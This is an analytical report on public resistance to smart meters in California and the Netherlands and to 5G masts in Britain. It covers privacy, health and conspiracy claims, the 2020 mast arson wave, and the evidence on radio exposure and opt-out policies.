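The day's total is 14.7 kilowatt-hours. After 30 such days, a mechanical meter would have advanced by 441, while the smart meter would have stored 720 separate figures. One day proves little, since the evening peak could come from a tumble dryer and a person can stay at home all day without using much power. A few weeks of readings show more clearly when the house is usually empty, which would interest a burglar, and a flat fortnight suggests a holiday. The sociologist David Hess writes in *Smart meters and public acceptance* (2014), which compares opposition across North America, that readings at 15-minute intervals make it possible to detect when people are at home and which appliances they use. Joshua Hart, who founded the campaign Stop Smart Meters, suggested that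 the data might even reveal which television programme someone is watching, as Michels reported for American public television in *Activists Want Smart Meters Gone, Say They're Bad for Health*. Hourly totals cannot reveal that, and a meter would have to report every few seconds to come close.

### From high bills to an opt-out

Between 2006 and 2010 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, authorised the large utilities to replace their mechanical meters. PG&E's programme cost $2.2 billion. The first serious trouble came in 2009, when hundreds of customers around Bakersfield, in the hot San Joaquin Valley, complained that their bills had soared after the new meters arrived, according to CalCoastNews' *New report confirms accuracy of SmartMeters* (2010). An army sergeant told the *New York Times* that after two tours in Iraq he had come home to find his electricity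 meter ripping him off. Two state senators, a Democrat and a Republican, took up the complaints, and in March 2010 the CPUC (2010) chose the Structure Group, a Houston consultancy, from 15 applicants to investigate, at a cost of $1.4 million.

Structure tested more than 750 smart meters and 147 mechanical ones, in the laboratory and in people's homes, and checked whether the readings produced correct bills. The CPUC (2010) announced that September that every smart meter tested was accurate, and so were the bills. Structure also reviewed 1,378 complaints and interviewed customers. Many had received no proper notice of the installation, PG&E had not dealt effectively with their questions, and the company had cancelled and reissued several bills in a row for some of them. The regulator had added to the confusion by closing complaints that customers considered unresolved. Commissioner Nancy Ryan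 said that better communication would help people see the meters as a benefit to them rather than an imposition.

Sources differ on why bills rose if the meters were accurate. Pleasanton Weekly's *Survey shows smart meter complaints coincided with recent heat waves* (2010) points to the weather, since people run their air conditioning more in a heat wave. Mother Jones' *Understanding the Smart Meter Backlash* reports that the old meters had been undercharging people and the new ones corrected the error. The regulator's account of the review does not mention undercharging, so the weather is the better-supported explanation.

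Structure Consulting Group's *PG&E Advanced Metering Assessment Report* (2010) states that the consultants relied on documents from PG&E and assumed that these were complete and free of fraud. That assumption matters more for the billing records than for the laboratory tests, which Structure ran itself. In July 2011, the acting director of the state's Division of Ratepayer Advocates was still urging the commission to establish what had caused the complaints and whether the whole system was accurate (Como, 2011). People who doubted the bills in 2011 therefore had support from an official consumer advocate, though the physical tests had already made a widespread fault in the meters unlikely.

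By the time the commission met to receive the review, the argument had largely shifted to health, which the review had not covered. About a dozen people spoke against the meters at the meeting, most of them about health. The centre of the protest moved from Bakersfield to the wealthy, liberal towns north of San Francisco. In Fairfax, a town of about 7,500 people, hundreds of residents put up "Smart meter not here" signs and a few locked their old meters in cages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Opponents of PG&E 'smart meters' stand firm*. Environmentalists worried about radio waves ended up allied with property owners and with the Tea Party, the conservative movement against big government, which held a gathering of meter opponents in Santa Barbara.

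Fairfax also had a complaint about procedure. The town had required a permit for wireless equipment since the late 1990s. According to *Protest of the Town of Fairfax, California, and the Alliance for Human* (2011), a legal filing by the town and the Alliance for Human and Environmental Health, PG&E had installed the units that collect data from the meters without applying for a permit or notifying the town. The town council imposed a moratorium on the meters. Eventually four counties, nine cities and one tribal community declared them illegal, and more than 30 other cities and towns passed resolutions asking the utilities to stop. PG&E replied that only the state commission had jurisdiction and that it would not honour any moratorium. It was probably right about the law, but residents who had gone through their elected council learned that the council's vote had no effect.

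PG&E spokesman Jeff Smith admitted to the Los Angeles Times that the company had at first treated the programme as "just a hardware replacement job" and had been too slow to realise how personal it was to some customers. An executive of the industry's lobby group responded to the opposition by calling the meters "automated metering devices" instead of "smart meters".

In March 2011 Michael Peevey, president of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), told PG&E to propose a way for customers who objected to opt out. The company offered to switch off the radio in the new meter for $135 to $270, plus $14 to $20 a month for someone to read it. A local estate agents' leader called this "extortion by a monopoly". On 1 February 2012 the CPUC approved a cheaper option, a mechanical meter for $75 plus $10 a month, or $10 plus $5 a month for customers with low incomes. The CPUC reasoned that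 people who opted out should bear the costs they caused, such as extra visits and monthly readings, but left open whether other customers or shareholders should pay part.

Far fewer people took the offer than the utilities had expected. More than 92,000 PG&E customers had asked to delay installation, which was free. By spring 2012 about a third of them had answered the company's letter about the new option, and about 15,000 had chosen a mechanical meter, according to Greentech Media's *California Rules on Analog Opt-Outs, Finalizes Smart Grid Metrics*. PG&E later told Michels that about 30,000 of its five million households, or 0.6 percent, had opted out. The company had first forecast 148,500 opt-outs and had cut the forecast to about 54,000 by 2014, according to Yip-Kikugawa's (2014) *Decision Regarding SmartMeter Opt-Out Provisions*, a draft ruling by the commission's administrative law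 judge. Southern California Edison had cut its forecast from 61,000 to about 25,000.

### Radio waves, privacy and the alleged plot

The health claim was the most common of the main objections and the weakest. Heating is the only well-established effect of radio waves on the body at typical power levels, and safety limits are meant to keep it far below a harmful level. The California Council on Science and Technology, which advises the state government, reviewed the evidence and found that emissions from smart meters were well within federal limits and unlikely to cause harm by heating. An engineering dean on the council's team measured a meter and a mobile phone for Michels and found that the phone's signal was about 20 times stronger. PG&E said the meter transmitted for about 45 seconds a day and calculated that a person would have to live beside one for 1,000 years to get the exposure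 a phone user gets in a month. The calculation is the utility's own, but even if it were wrong by a factor of 100, the phone user's exposure would still be far higher.

Opponents replied that the limits protect only against heating, and that some studies of phones had found other biological effects. The council agreed that such effects remained unclear. Hess declines to take sides and describes experts as "sharply divided", which gives a dissenting minority too much weight. Hess points out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency raised concerns about phones in 2011. The agency classed radio-frequency fields as possibly carcinogenic, on limited evidence that mostly concerned heavy phone use. The phone research also weakens the opponents' case, because evidence that is ambiguous for a transmitter held to the head is weaker still for a box on an outside wall. People who reported insomnia,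 migraines or heart trouble may well have had real symptoms, but these complaints are common, and having one after an installation is not enough to identify the cause.

The privacy claim was sound, at least about what the data could show. In April 2011 Fairfax's lawyers wrote that the readings would show when people wake up, take a hot bath and go on holiday, and that the commission had not yet set safeguards. They cited *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant before using a heat sensor to look for cannabis lamps inside a house. California had passed a law in 2010 requiring utilities to get a customer's consent before sharing usage data with commercial third parties, but installation was already well under way. Helen Burt, a senior PG&E executive, told Michels that the company neither sold nor shared its customers' data.

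Only a small part of the campaign was conspiracy opposition in the strict sense. Of the 75 North American groups and websites that Hess examined, seven were clearly right-wing. These tended to link the meters to Agenda 21, a non-binding United Nations programme for sustainable development, and to allege that the government planned to spy on individuals. In Texas, the founder of one such group used a gun to turn away an installer. Hess offers no evidence that the meters were part of any such plan, and the commission had published its reasons for wanting them. But two things that did happen in secret gave suspicious people good reason to distrust the utilities.

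### The manager called Ralph

William Devereaux ran PG&E's meter programme and represented it in public. Between October 2009 and October 2010 he spoke at 16 public meetings, and over a slightly longer period he briefed the regulator's staff 13 times. In the summer and autumn of 2010 he also took part in opponents' online discussions under the name "Ralph Florea". The regulator's staff report their findings in *Investigation Report of Pacific Gas & Electric Company's Violation of Public Utilities* (Poschl, 2012). Devereaux first posted on Joshua Hart's blog, telling readers that decades of research had found no biological effects. In September he joined a private group for activists and stayed for about two months. While there, he wrote to all its members to attack Hart's views on climate change.

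In November he applied to join a group for county campaign leaders and forgot that the header of his email showed his real name. Sandi Maurer, the moderator, asked how he had become involved. Writing as "Ralph", he answered that he lived in Oakland and wanted to see how he could help. Maurer asked whether he was the head of PG&E's meter programme, and said the group would love his help getting a moratorium. He did not reply. The *San Jose Mercury News* reported the story on 9 November 2010, and he resigned the next day.

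Devereaux forwarded messages from the private groups to colleagues, including his boss and the company's director of legal affairs. Poschl writes that senior managers failed to stop him on six occasions between September and November, and the staff concluded that the managers had condoned or approved of what he did. Maurer's organisation, the EMF Safety Network, was then opposing PG&E in an open case before the commission, so one party was secretly trying to get information from the other.

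The staff concluded that PG&E had broken its legal duty to provide just and reasonable service. In April 2013 the commission approved a settlement between its staff, PG&E and a consumer group, without ever ruling on that charge after a full hearing. PG&E paid $390,000 to the state, revised its social media rules and funded three training courses (CPUC (2013)). The payment was about 0.02% of the programme's cost. Devereaux's posts about radio waves were mostly defensible, and he could have made them under his own name. By concealing his identity, he gave people who already suspected the company of deceiving them a documented example.

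### What the Sacramento utility gave the police

The most serious misuse of meter data came to light at a different utility, the publicly owned Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), which has about 650,000 customers. For more than a decade, SMUD searched customer records at the request of police looking for indoor cannabis growers, and passed on more than 33,000 tips about households with high use. These figures come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers sued the utility and the city in September 2022. Several times a year, the police asked for lists covering whole zip codes. SMUD also examined hourly readings for patterns that suggested cannabis growing. A room of lamps on a timer, for instance, would show up as steady use at the same hours every day.

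Police could have asked for a similar list of heavy users before smart meters existed, because drawing one up requires only monthly totals. Hourly readings made the search more revealing but not reliable. SMUD's own analysts conceded that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high use, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). The threshold for suspicion was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014, about sixteen times what the invented household above uses, and it fell over the years.

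Alfonso Nguyen, one of the people who sued, lives with his elderly mother and uses a wheelchair. In his account, published in the EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. The first time, one of them pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant. The second time, they told him SMUD had reported high use, accused him of growing cannabis and called him a liar. One deputy put a hand on his gun. Nguyen says he has never grown cannabis. The EFF also alleged that the scheme targeted Asian residents, who received more than 85 percent of nearly $100 million in fines over two years, and that a police official had removed non-Asian names from one list. The court based its judgment on the privacy statute and made no finding of ethnic targeting.

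Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled on 20 November 2025 and entered judgment on 8 January 2026. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) states that SMUD broke its duty of confidentiality under the state's Public Utilities Code. The law lets a utility help with an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD had drafted a form for the police that already contained those words. Chang concluded that routine requests for the records of everyone in a zip code, with no sign that a crime had occurred, were not an investigation. She ordered SMUD to stop supplying such lists, but rejected the claim that the searches violated the state constitution and did not hold the city or its police chief liable.

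A court has now documented this function creep. The case shows that an assurance from one utility's management is weak evidence of what another utility will do with the same kind of data, and that a law requiring confidentiality did not protect customers until someone sued. It does not show that anybody introduced smart meters to find cannabis.

### The Dutch Senate and the right to refuse

In the Netherlands, parliament took up the privacy objection before installers had fitted most of the meters. The government's bills would have made smart meters compulsory and had them transmit each household's consumption data every 15 minutes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this would break privacy rules. Hess, drawing on the work of the legal scholars Colette Cuijpers and Bert-Jaap Koops, recounts that the economics minister then cut the readings to one a day, except for households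 that agreed to quarter-hourly readings. In 2009 the Senate still refused to make the meters mandatory.

Under the law that followed in 2011, a household could refuse the meter at no charge, or accept it and tell the grid company not to read it remotely. National installation began in 2015. By the end of 2020 more than 80 percent of households had a smart meter, and not all of the rest had refused one. California came closer to full coverage by charging people who refused. The Dutch scheme gave up some coverage but changed what people had objected to. The grid company did not collect quarter-hourly readings without a household's consent, so households that worried about the readings did not have to trust a promise about how they would be used.

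The Dutch result doesn't isolate the effect of privacy rules, because the Netherlands and California differed in other ways. Dutch opposition centred on privacy, and health was a much smaller issue than in California. Many European meters also send their data through the power cable instead of by radio. Dutch opponents had a national chamber that could stop the law, whereas Fairfax had a town council that the utility felt free to ignore.

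### Rapid rollouts and missing opt-outs

Hess looked for the conditions that make opposition stronger. He started with 87 websites on a list kept by the EMF Safety Network, the organisation that Devereaux had tried to deceive, and 75 of them gave usable reasons for opposing the meters. He then searched news reports from California, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon, Vermont and British Columbia, found 499, and analysed the 120 that discussed public concerns. Finally, he wrote short case studies of how officials in each place responded.

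Health was the most common objection to smart meters almost everywhere. It appeared in 94 of the 120 news reports, or 78 percent, while cost and privacy each appeared in about a third. Michigan's regulator found a similar order in the 397 public comments it received, with 77 percent mentioning health and 49 percent privacy. But 44 of the 75 groups listed several grievances, so convincing them that radio waves were harmless would not have removed all their objections. Stories about cost tended to appear when a rollout began and stories about health after the meters were installed, as happened in California.

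British Columbia is the clearest example of haste and compulsion provoking opposition. The provincial government set a deadline of 2012, kept the independent utilities commission from reviewing the project and allowed no opt-out. When people locked up their old meters, the utility, BC Hydro, sent letters saying it would break the locks, which caused widespread outrage. Fifty-nine municipalities passed resolutions asking for a moratorium or an opt-out. In January 2013, with 1.7 million meters installed and 85,000 to go, BC Hydro stopped installing them without the owner's permission. In one part of the province, 18.3 percent of customers then declined, far more than anywhere else in the study.

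Hess infers that opposition is stronger where utilities install meters quickly and don't let customers opt out. He also found that the party out of power often took up the opposition. In British Columbia, a right-leaning government promoted the meters and the left-wing opposition attacked them. In the United States, where people associated the meters with the Obama administration, the Tea Party opposed them. This fits Uscinski and colleagues' finding that political defeat is linked to suspicion.

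Hess's evidence is too weak to establish that the lack of an opt-out causes opposition. He chose the seven states because they had already adopted opt-out policies, which protest often helped bring about, so he had no proper comparison group of places that installed meters quickly and met no resistance. The list of websites came from an organisation concerned with electromagnetic fields, which probably inflates the share that mention health, and newspapers may be more likely to report a resident's fears than a complaint about tariffs. Hess presents his conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. One is that wired meters attract less opposition, and Idaho offers some support for it. The utility there used wires, read the meters four times a day and met only scattered individual objections, but Idaho differs from California in many other ways.

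### Whether a paid opt-out satisfies anyone

Campaigners said from the start that an opt-out fee defeated the purpose of letting people refuse the meters. One activist told Michels that many people saw it as extortion to be charged for keeping a harmful device off their homes. In a January 2013 brief, the EMF Safety Network (2013) asked the commission to let customers keep or restore mechanical meters free of charge, make shareholders cover the cost, and refund the fees already collected. Some Californians also reported taking a day off work to let in a meter reader who never came. In Maine, opponents appealed against the fee to the state's highest court and then backed a bill to abolish it. Michigan's attorney general called the state's fees excessive.

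Opt-out rates suggest that the price did put people off. Hess and Michels give the figures from which this table takes its shares.

| Place | Cost of refusing | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Nothing | 4% |
| Maryland | Nothing (postponement only) | 3% |
| Maine | $40, then $12 a month | 1% |
| Nevada | $53, then $9 a month | 0.6% (on the postponement list) |
| PG&E, California | $75, then $10 a month | 0.6% |

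These places differ in politics, publicity and timing, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the fee. But about 3 to 4 percent of people refused the meter where refusing was free, compared with 1 percent or fewer where there was a fee. Some Californians who wanted to refuse probably accepted the meter because of the fee, and utilities were wrong if they took the low refusal rates as proof that customers were content. In Vermont, 96 percent of customers did not opt out even though it was free, which is stronger evidence of acceptance, or at least indifference, than any figure from California.

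The fee did not cover the cost of the opt-out. Yip-Kikugawa's draft would have let PG&E recover up to $35.3 million for the first two years, or about $650 for each of the 54,000 customers it expected. A customer paying the full rate would have contributed $315 over the same period. Yip-Kikugawa kept the fees down so that they would not "unreasonably deter" people, and accepted a consumer group's argument that very high fees were unfair to customers who had never wanted a smart meter.

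Individual opt-outs had a more basic flaw for people worried about radio waves, because those who kept a mechanical meter still lived near their neighbours' transmitters. PG&E's meters form a mesh, in which each one passes on its neighbours' readings until they reach a collection unit. Fairfax therefore asked to opt out as a whole town. The draft ruling rejected the request because the state constitution gives the commission powers over utilities that it cannot hand to local councils. It also cited the fact that the vast majority of customers had not opted out. The second reason is strong, because a town-wide refusal would have taken the meter away from residents who wanted it.

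The commission handled the health question less well. Health was the main reason people gave for objecting, but the commission had excluded it from this part of the case in advance. According to the draft, testimony about health, or against having any fee at all, would "contribute nothing to this decision", and the commission would take this into account when it reimbursed participants for their work. When the commission issued its final ruling in December 2014, the Center for Electrosmog Prevention asked for a rehearing because health had been excluded. The commission could have tested the existing evidence on radio emissions in a public hearing. Opponents might still have rejected the outcome, but they would have had less reason to say that nobody had listened.

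The paid opt-out did not satisfy organised campaigners, and there was little reason to expect it to. It did leave only a small group of households in open conflict with their utility, and it gave them a recognised way to refuse. A free opt-out would probably have been fairer. At Vermont's refusal rate, about 200,000 PG&E households would have used it instead of 30,000.

California has since softened the terms, and its final rules end the charges three years after a customer opts out. Peevey had proposed such a limit in an alternative draft, according to the CPUC's *Digest of Differences Between Administrative Law Judge Amy Yip-Kikugawa's Proposed Decision*. PG&E's *Opt-out program* still offers a mechanical meter to any residential customer. An employee reads the meter every other month, and the monthly charge ends after 36 months, so customers pay at most $435, or $190 if they have a low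 income.

The dispute over who may see the data is less settled. The EFF now warns every public utility in California not to give customers' usage records to the police without evidence that a particular crime has occurred. But the Sacramento ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind judges elsewhere in the state.

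## 5G masts and the arson attacks of 2020

Households in California could pay to have the transmitter taken off their own wall, but nobody can opt out of a mobile phone mast, which transmits all day to a whole neighbourhood. 5G, the fifth generation of mobile technology, is a communications network rather than a safety measure, although people make emergency calls over it. This report includes it because it has most of the qualities that Slovic found made people fear a hazard: it is new, they cannot see it, and they did not choose it. In the spring of 2020 some people decided that 5G was a weapon, and arsonists began setting fire to masts.

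### How much radio energy reaches people near a mast

Radio waves, light and X-rays are all electromagnetic radiation, which travels in packets of energy called photons. The higher the frequency, the more energy each photon carries. X-ray photons have enough to knock electrons out of atoms, which can damage DNA. This process, called ionisation, takes roughly 10 electronvolts. A photon at 3.5 gigahertz, in the middle of the band that carried Britain's first 5G services, has about 0.000014 electronvolts, some 700,000 times too little. A more powerful mast sends out more photons, but the energy of each one stays the same. Together the photons can warm tissue, as a microwave oven does. Heating remains the only consistently established effect of 5G, as of earlier generations, according to *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, an article on communicating 5G risks.

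The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), which the World Health Organization formally recognises, sets limits on public exposure to electromagnetic fields. *Electromagnetic field (EMF) measurements near 5G mobile phone base stations* (2021), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives these limits in watts per square metre, averaged over six minutes. Between 400 and 2,000 megahertz, the limit is the frequency in megahertz divided by 200, so it is 4 watts per square metre at 800 megahertz and 9 at 1,800. Above 2,000 megahertz, where most 5G operates, it is 10. Ofcom measures each band as a percentage of its own limit and adds the percentages together, so a total of 100 would mean that the mast had reached the limit.

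| Ofcom survey | Highest total (% of limit) |
|---|---|
| First 5G sites, early 2020 | 1.5 |
| All 5G sites, 2020 to October 2021 | 7.1 |
| Luton, July 2024, 1.5 m above the ground | 0.06 |
| Luton, July 2024, level with the antenna and 5 m away | 4.05 |
| Liverpool Street, London, February 2026 | 0.48 |

After the 7.1 percent reading, the next highest in those two years was 1.5 percent. In the band used for 5G, Ofcom found at most 0.04 percent of the limit, or 4 thousandths of a watt per square metre. In its early 2020 results, the largest contribution at every site came from 2G, 3G and 4G, so people who feared radio waves had less reason to fear 5G than the older equipment that had been on the same masts for years.

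The Luton readings come from Ofcom's *EMF measurements around a monopole base station* (2025). Residents had written to Ofcom about slim street masts close to their homes. Ofcom usually measures at about chest height, which gives little information about exposure in an upstairs bedroom. Their concern was reasonable, because five metres from the mast, the reading level with the antenna was nearly 100 times the reading near the ground, though still less than a twentieth of the limit. Ofcom's *ICNIRP Measurement Report* (2026) shows readings between 0.05 and 0.48 percent of the limit at five spots around Liverpool Street.

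These percentages are no answer to the objection, also raised in the smart-meter dispute, that the limits guard only against heating. That objection has to be tested against research on disease, and the WHO commissioned 12 systematic reviews of that research. Ken Karipidis of the Australian radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, led the two on cancer in people. The first found no association between mobile phone use and cancers of the head (ARPANSA, 2024). ARPANSA's *New study adds to evidence that mobile phones are not associated with cancer* (2025) reports that the second found no association between radio waves and leukaemia, lymphoma, or cancers of the thyroid and mouth. Karipidis (2025) explains that the first review covered the most investigated cancers and the second covered less-studied ones, so the second result rests on less evidence.

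Critics have not accepted the reviews. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025), an article in *Environmental Health*, argues that all 12 together "provide no assurance of safety". *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, a reply to another critic, acknowledges that several reviews could not draw confident conclusions because the underlying studies were poor, but points out that no expert group in 15 years has reported consistent, confirmed harm below the limits. Both papers can be right, because studies too poor to rule out a small effect are not evidence that one exists.

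The WHO's cancer agency has classified radio waves as possibly carcinogenic since 2011. Its advisers asked in 2019 and 2024 for a new evaluation as a high priority. *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*, which favours stricter rules, reports that the agency has not yet announced a date. A resident who wants that evaluation is making an ordinary objection. None of this research gives any reason to think that radio waves could create or spread a virus.

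### From a Gateshead streetlight to Wuhan

People protested against 3G too, but the British campaign against 5G began in earnest with streetlights. VICE's *How Britain Fell for the 5G Conspiracy Theory* recounts that in 2016 a woman in Gateshead, in north-east England, told her neighbour Mark Steele that the new lights outside her home were giving her daily nosebleeds. Steele concluded that they hid a 5G network. In April 2018 a man climbed a lamppost and smashed its top, convinced that 5G antennas were "killing everyone". The council announced on Facebook that it did not use 5G in its streetlights and that they were "not killing all the birds and insects". The denial went viral and brought the story into the national press. According to one tabloid-style headline, nobody believed the council. Another anti-5G campaigner checked the claim and wrote a post of nearly 6,000 words arguing that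 the lampposts contained no 5G.

In late 2018, a Facebook post blaming a 5G test for the deaths of hundreds of birds in the Netherlands received more than 125,000 shares. The birds had died, but nobody had been testing 5G in the area. By 2019, the Russian state network RT was broadcasting segments that linked 5G to cancer, autism and infertility. The belief that 5G was harmful was already widespread before the COVID-19 pandemic.

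*'Corona? 5G? or both?'* (Bruns, Harrington and Hurcombe, 2020) examines 89,664 public Facebook posts from 1 January to 12 April 2020 that mentioned 5G together with a word for the virus or the pandemic. The few posts from early January mostly repeated an older story that a secret elite planned to exterminate most of humanity with fluoridated water, vaccines, genetically modified food and 5G. On 20 January, a French blog post noted that Wuhan had been rolling out 5G and linked this to the outbreak there. The post reached 13 pages and groups with at least 65,000 followers.

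A German alternative-medicine site made the same connection a week later, on pages with ten times as many followers. Its article also called for better European regulation and cited an open letter from 180 scientists and doctors, mixing an ordinary objection with the new claim much as the anti-fluoride text did. An English post in the forum of an entertainment site, published the same day, reached pages with 1.1 million followers. On 28 January a conspiracy blog added that the virus might be a bioweapon from a Wuhan laboratory and that 5G could activate it. Follower counts overstate readership, because people don't see every post from the pages they follow, but the daily number of posts also rose, from fewer than 30 to between 80 and 220 during February.

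Bruns and colleagues suspect that British politics helped the rumour spread. At the end of January the government allowed the Chinese company Huawei to help build the country's 5G network, against the advice of the United States. The dispute over who should control the equipment was real, and it put 5G in the news the same week the rumour took off. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show how many people came to the rumour through the Huawei news.

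Hashtags expressing belief in the theory also appeared on Twitter at the end of January and peaked at the beginning of April (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2021, *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*). Much of the traffic came from people who rejected the idea, and those who mocked the hashtag helped it to trend. In a sample of 233 tweets from the days around the first fires, 35 percent linked 5G to the virus and 32 percent denounced the theory (Ahmed, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues, 2020, *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory*).

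By then the theory had many versions. Some people thought 5G weakened the immune system, others that it caused the illness directly, and others that there was no virus and lockdown was a cover for putting up more masts. Popular posts set a map of 5G coverage beside a map of infections. The maps looked alike because operators built 5G first in crowded cities, where the virus spread fastest. Mischa Dohler, a 5G engineer at King's College London, pointed out to VICE that Iran had a severe outbreak and no 5G.

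Nobody knows how many Britons believed any of this. In a survey from early May 2020, more than 20 percent agreed at least a little that 5G caused the coronavirus, and 1.8 percent agreed completely. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories*, a long-term study of the rumour, reports the criticism that the survey offered four ways to agree and only one to disagree. A Norwegian survey with balanced answers found 2.4 percent agreement, even for the milder statement that 5G had an effect on the spread of the disease. The two countries differ, but a gap this large makes the 20 percent figure hard to believe.

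### The fires of April 2020

On 2 April a mast burned in Birmingham. At ten the next evening a telecommunications box caught fire in Liverpool, and an hour later a mast burned in the same city. The New York Times' *How a 5G Coronavirus Conspiracy Theory Fueled Arson and Harassment in Britain* reports more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism that month and about 80 incidents of harassment of technicians at work, based on police reports and a trade group's figures. VICE gives higher totals, with attacks on more than 50 masts and harassment of more than 120 engineers. *Detecting nuance in conspiracy discourse* cites at least 80 burned towers. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the sources counted at different times and did not all count the same things.

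Many of the masts did not carry 5G. Officials warned that the fires were disrupting the emergency services during a pandemic. Similar attacks took place in more than a dozen countries, according to Northumbria University's *Belief in 5G COVID-19 conspiracy theories linked to violence, reveals Northumbria study* (2020). In Peru, villagers held technicians captive.

British officials blamed the conspiracy theory for the attacks, and the people who harassed engineers usually cited it as their reason. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* acknowledges that most of the arsonists were never identified, so their motives remain unknown. Some may have been bored teenagers copying a fire they had seen online. But the fires clustered suddenly in the weeks when the rumour peaked, which makes the theory by far the most likely cause of most of them.

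### A survey of support for the attacks

On 10 April, eight days after the Birmingham fire, the psychologists Jolley and Paterson of Northumbria University asked 601 Britons what they thought of such attacks (*Pylons ablaze*, 2020). They had registered their analyses in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the best-looking result afterwards. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the respondents, 436 were women and the average age was 34, so the sample did not represent the British public.

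The respondents first answered five questions on conspiracy mentality and then rated five statements about 5G, for instance that the truth about its link with COVID-19 "is being kept from the public". They then answered 15 questions about how angry they felt at that moment. After reading a short news report about fires at masts in Birmingham, Liverpool and Merseyside, they rated from 1 to 7 how justified the fires were and how likely they would be to do such a thing themselves. They also rated other responses, some violent and some peaceful. The last 20 questions measured paranoia, the sense that other people mean to harm oneself personally and not just society at large.

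Most respondents rejected both the theory and the arson. Average scores were 1.93 for belief in the theory, 1.72 for thinking the fires justified and 1.23 for willingness to take part. But belief correlated strongly with thinking the fires justified (.53) and less strongly with willingness to take part (.31). The first correlation is far stronger than those Biddlestone and colleagues found between psychological motives and conspiracy belief.

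Jolley and Paterson expected anger to explain the connection. They reasoned that people who believe someone is deliberately making them ill become angry, and that anger makes violence seem acceptable. They tested this with a statistical model that separates the part of the association that runs through anger from the rest, controlling for age, gender, education, experience of COVID-19 and conspiracy mentality.

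| Response to the mast fires | Total association with belief | Part that runs through anger |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking them justified | .44 | .01 |
| Willingness to do the same | .19 | .01 |

Anger therefore accounts for about 2 percent of the first association and 5 percent of the second. Both shares are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are too small to support the paper's conclusion that anger explains the relationship. They may be small because the study measured how angry people felt in general, not how angry they were with phone companies or the government, a weakness that Jolley and Paterson acknowledge.

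Paranoia made a similarly small difference. The path through anger to willingness was .010 among the most paranoid respondents and about zero among the least paranoid. For thinking the fires justified, the estimate could not be distinguished from zero even in the most paranoid group. In the university's announcement, Paterson suggested that weakening the link between anger and violence might be an effective first approach. On these figures, doing so would leave nearly all of the association between belief and support for the fires unchanged.

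A single survey also cannot establish what causes what. Believing that masts spread a deadly disease may well lead people to excuse burning them. But someone who already hated the phone companies could have adopted the theory because it made the fires look like self-defence, or a general hostility to authority could have produced both the belief and the support for violence. The statistical model puts belief first, then anger, then support for violence, and it would produce figures for that order even if the real one were different. To establish the real order, researchers would need to change people's beliefs in an experiment or question the same people repeatedly. Very few respondents said they might burn a mast, so the results on willingness depend on a handful of people describing what they might do.

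### Why the wave passed

Talk about the theory faded quickly. Kauk and colleagues found that the hashtags had almost vanished by the end of June 2020. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* (Erokhin, Yosipof and Komendantova, 2022) covers 1.269 million tweets about eight theories up to November 2021. The 5G theory was among those that peaked early and then declined sharply. Tweets are an imperfect substitute for a monthly count of fires, but they are the best evidence on timing.

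Facebook began removing anti-5G pages in early April, after the largest British group gained 3,000 members in 24 hours. The decline followed soon afterwards, which could mean that removal worked or that the rumour was about to run out of new listeners anyway. Kauk and colleagues tried to separate such effects with a model that treats belief as an infection passing from person to person. In their simulations, fact-checking worked well if it came early, while deleting tweets had a moderate effect but remained useful later. These are estimates of what countermeasures could have done, and they depend on how closely belief behaves like a virus.

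Published measurements did not prevent the attacks. Ofcom released its first 5G readings, from 16 sites, on 21 February 2020, according to the operators' trade body, Mobile UK (2020). The first mast burned six weeks later. Ofcom published statements on the vandalism and the coronavirus myth on 7 and 17 April, according to its *Electromagnetic fields*, when the theory was at or past its peak. Bruns and colleagues suggest that official denials may even have emboldened believers, who could cite them as proof of a cover-up. They did not test this, though the Gateshead council's Facebook post shows how a denial can publicise a rumour. Trials of debunking offer better evidence on whether denials embolden believers.

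There is little evidence that policing ended the wave, since police did not identify most of the arsonists. The end of the first lockdown is a more plausible cause, because during it people had been shut indoors, frightened and online for much of the day. But Britain went into lockdown again in November 2020 and January 2021, and the 5G theory did not return to its earlier prominence on Twitter. The theory's loss of novelty fits that pattern better, but this explanation would fit almost any rumour that rose and fell, so it deserves less confidence than the fit suggests.

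Ofcom did close some gaps that ordinary critics could fairly complain about. In 2000 a government-appointed expert group recommended independent checks of masts, and regulators ran a national programme until 2012, when Ofcom began measuring only on request. Its surveys before 2020 did not include the bands that operators were about to use for 5G, so someone who asked in 2019 what a new mast emitted in those bands could not find the answer there. In October 2020 Fenton (2020) told other European regulators that Ofcom was adding a condition to spectrum licences requiring operators to comply with the international limits. Most licences now contain it. These changes came too late to prevent the fires, and letters about masts near homes continued to arrive, but Ofcom can now answer them with measurements and a rule it can enforce.

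### A weather radar in Oklahoma

In May 2025 a similar suspicion fell on weather radars, which are used to warn people of danger. Cusick (2025), in *NOAA warns of conspiracy-driven threat to weather towers*, reported that the US weather agency had told staff to watch over its radar towers. An anti-government group was trying to organise "penetration drills" at the sites and meant to damage or destroy what it took to be "weather weapons". The Washington Post's *Anti-government group threatens crucial weather radars, NOAA warns* identified the group as Veterans on Patrol and said the agency knew of no specific or credible threat at the time.

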